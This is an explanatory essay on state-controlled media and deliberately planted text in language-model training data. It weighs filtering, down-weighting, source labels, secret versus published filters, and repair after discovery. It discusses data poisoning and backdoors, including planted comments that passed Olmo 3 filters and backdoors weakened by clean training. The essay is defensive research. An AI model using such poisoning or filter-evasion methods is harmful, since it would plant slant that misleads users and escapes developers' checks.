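| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
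| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

Removing only controlled outlets would leave all of the Māori text and nearly all of the Hausa text, but it would remove a tenth of the Uyghur pages. Under the 2025 labels, this filter could also remove Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that has reported in Uyghur on subjects Chinese state media avoid.

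Filtering out text can make a model worse in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) presents evidence against filtering at all when training data is limited, as it is in most small languages. But leaving everything in is also risky, because speakers of these languages are the most exposed to a single government's account of events.

Giving the text less weight is a compromise. If a developer sampled controlled Uyghur outlets half as often, their share of the Uyghur training text would fall from about 10.4% to 5.5%, and the model would still train on about half of their pages in a single pass. Nobody has shown how much this would reduce slant.

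### Labels instead of deletion

A developer could also keep the text and tell the model where the text came from. Models normally don't get this information in pretraining. *The SMeL Test* (2025) finds that models struggle to judge the sources they are given, and suggests that the lack of source information in pretraining is one reason.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a simple remedy, putting each page's web address before its text. Models trained this way learned more from the same amount of data. Users could also steer these models by placing a real or invented address before a question. Scrambled addresses worked as well, which suggests that the models mainly learned to group pages by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them.

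Some evidence suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to either "TechNews" or "BusinessNews". Other training examples agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. The models learned to give answers that matched the more reliable outlet's descriptions.

Quality labels have produced conflicting results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that they did not noticeably speed up training. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that keeping lower-quality text with a quality label worked better than deleting it, and that the advantage grew with more computing power. Neither paper tested propaganda, which can be very well written.

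*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe training passages. When the model later wrote an answer, software steered it away from continuations likely to produce the marker. A developer might mark state-controlled media the same way, though this would sometimes steer the model away from accurate government announcements.

A warning alone is much less promising. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained models on documents containing repeated statements that a claim was false. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 2024 Olympic 100 metres. The models' average belief in the invented claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, according to the paper's abstract. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* adds that the effect persisted when the documents were labelled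 as coming from an unreliable source. Specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief only to 39.9%.

A source label can therefore help a model tell one group of pages from another without stopping it from believing their claims. It would be safest to use such labels to control what the model writes, as the marker in *Safety Pretraining* does, and to test separately whether its beliefs have changed. Developers can label only the sponsors they know about, so while *Encounter*'s sponsor was secret, a label would have named only the magazine.

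### Publishing the filters

Open projects publish their sources and filtering tools, so anyone planning to plant text could test it against them. Graf and colleagues raise this risk but note that nobody has yet measured how much the published information would help an attacker.

For now, keeping training data and filtering rules secret would probably protect developers only a little. Planted comments already passed the Olmo 3 filters at roughly the same rate as ordinary ones, without being tailored to pass. Openness also made most of the evidence on this subject possible, including the counts of state media in FineWeb and the searches with OLMoTrace. A developer could publish its corpus and main rules but keep a few checks private, such as the exact pattern of growth that makes a site suspicious. Outsiders could still find what those checks had missed.

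### Repairing a model after discovery

Further training can weaken planted behaviour without a full retrain. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, post-training on general chat and safety examples removed most of the planted preference from the two largest models. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. DFRLab argues that if investigators expose a campaign after a model has learned from it, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", but this is too strong as a general rule.

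Training on bad text can make a model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of a small Olmo model on different proportions of toxic text. The versions trained on more toxic text gave more toxic answers at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly internally. The researchers could therefore suppress it as they generated text, with less damage to their other abilities. Political slant may be harder to isolate, because it can consist of what an answer leaves out.

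DFRLab's claim is more persuasive if the aim is to guarantee that no influence remains. Post-training might stop a model from praising a government when asked obvious questions but leave its other answers unchanged. Waight and colleagues likewise call the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers just "a visible symptom". They cite earlier work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without harming the model.

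Retraining works only if the developer can find the text to remove. Deleting the Pravda network's pages would leave the same stories from the Russian outlets it copies. With *Encounter*, a developer would have to decide whether to remove every essay, including the many that had nothing to do with the CIA's aims.

The repair should depend on what the campaign planted and when it entered training. For a few false claims, a developer could add corrections in post-training, then test the model with reworded questions in several languages. If the text entered only in a late stage of training, the developer could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and retrain from there without it. If a large collection of texts has given the model a broad slant, leaving the collection out of the next model may be more practical, since most developers will train one within a year or two anyway.

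In the meantime, a developer can warn users about the affected subjects and supply the chatbot with reliable documents when someone asks about them. Mayne and colleagues found that models identified the invented claims as false when the documents and their warnings were placed in a prompt rather than used for training. A correction retrieved when a user asks a question may therefore work better than the same correction in the training data, and a developer can add it within days.
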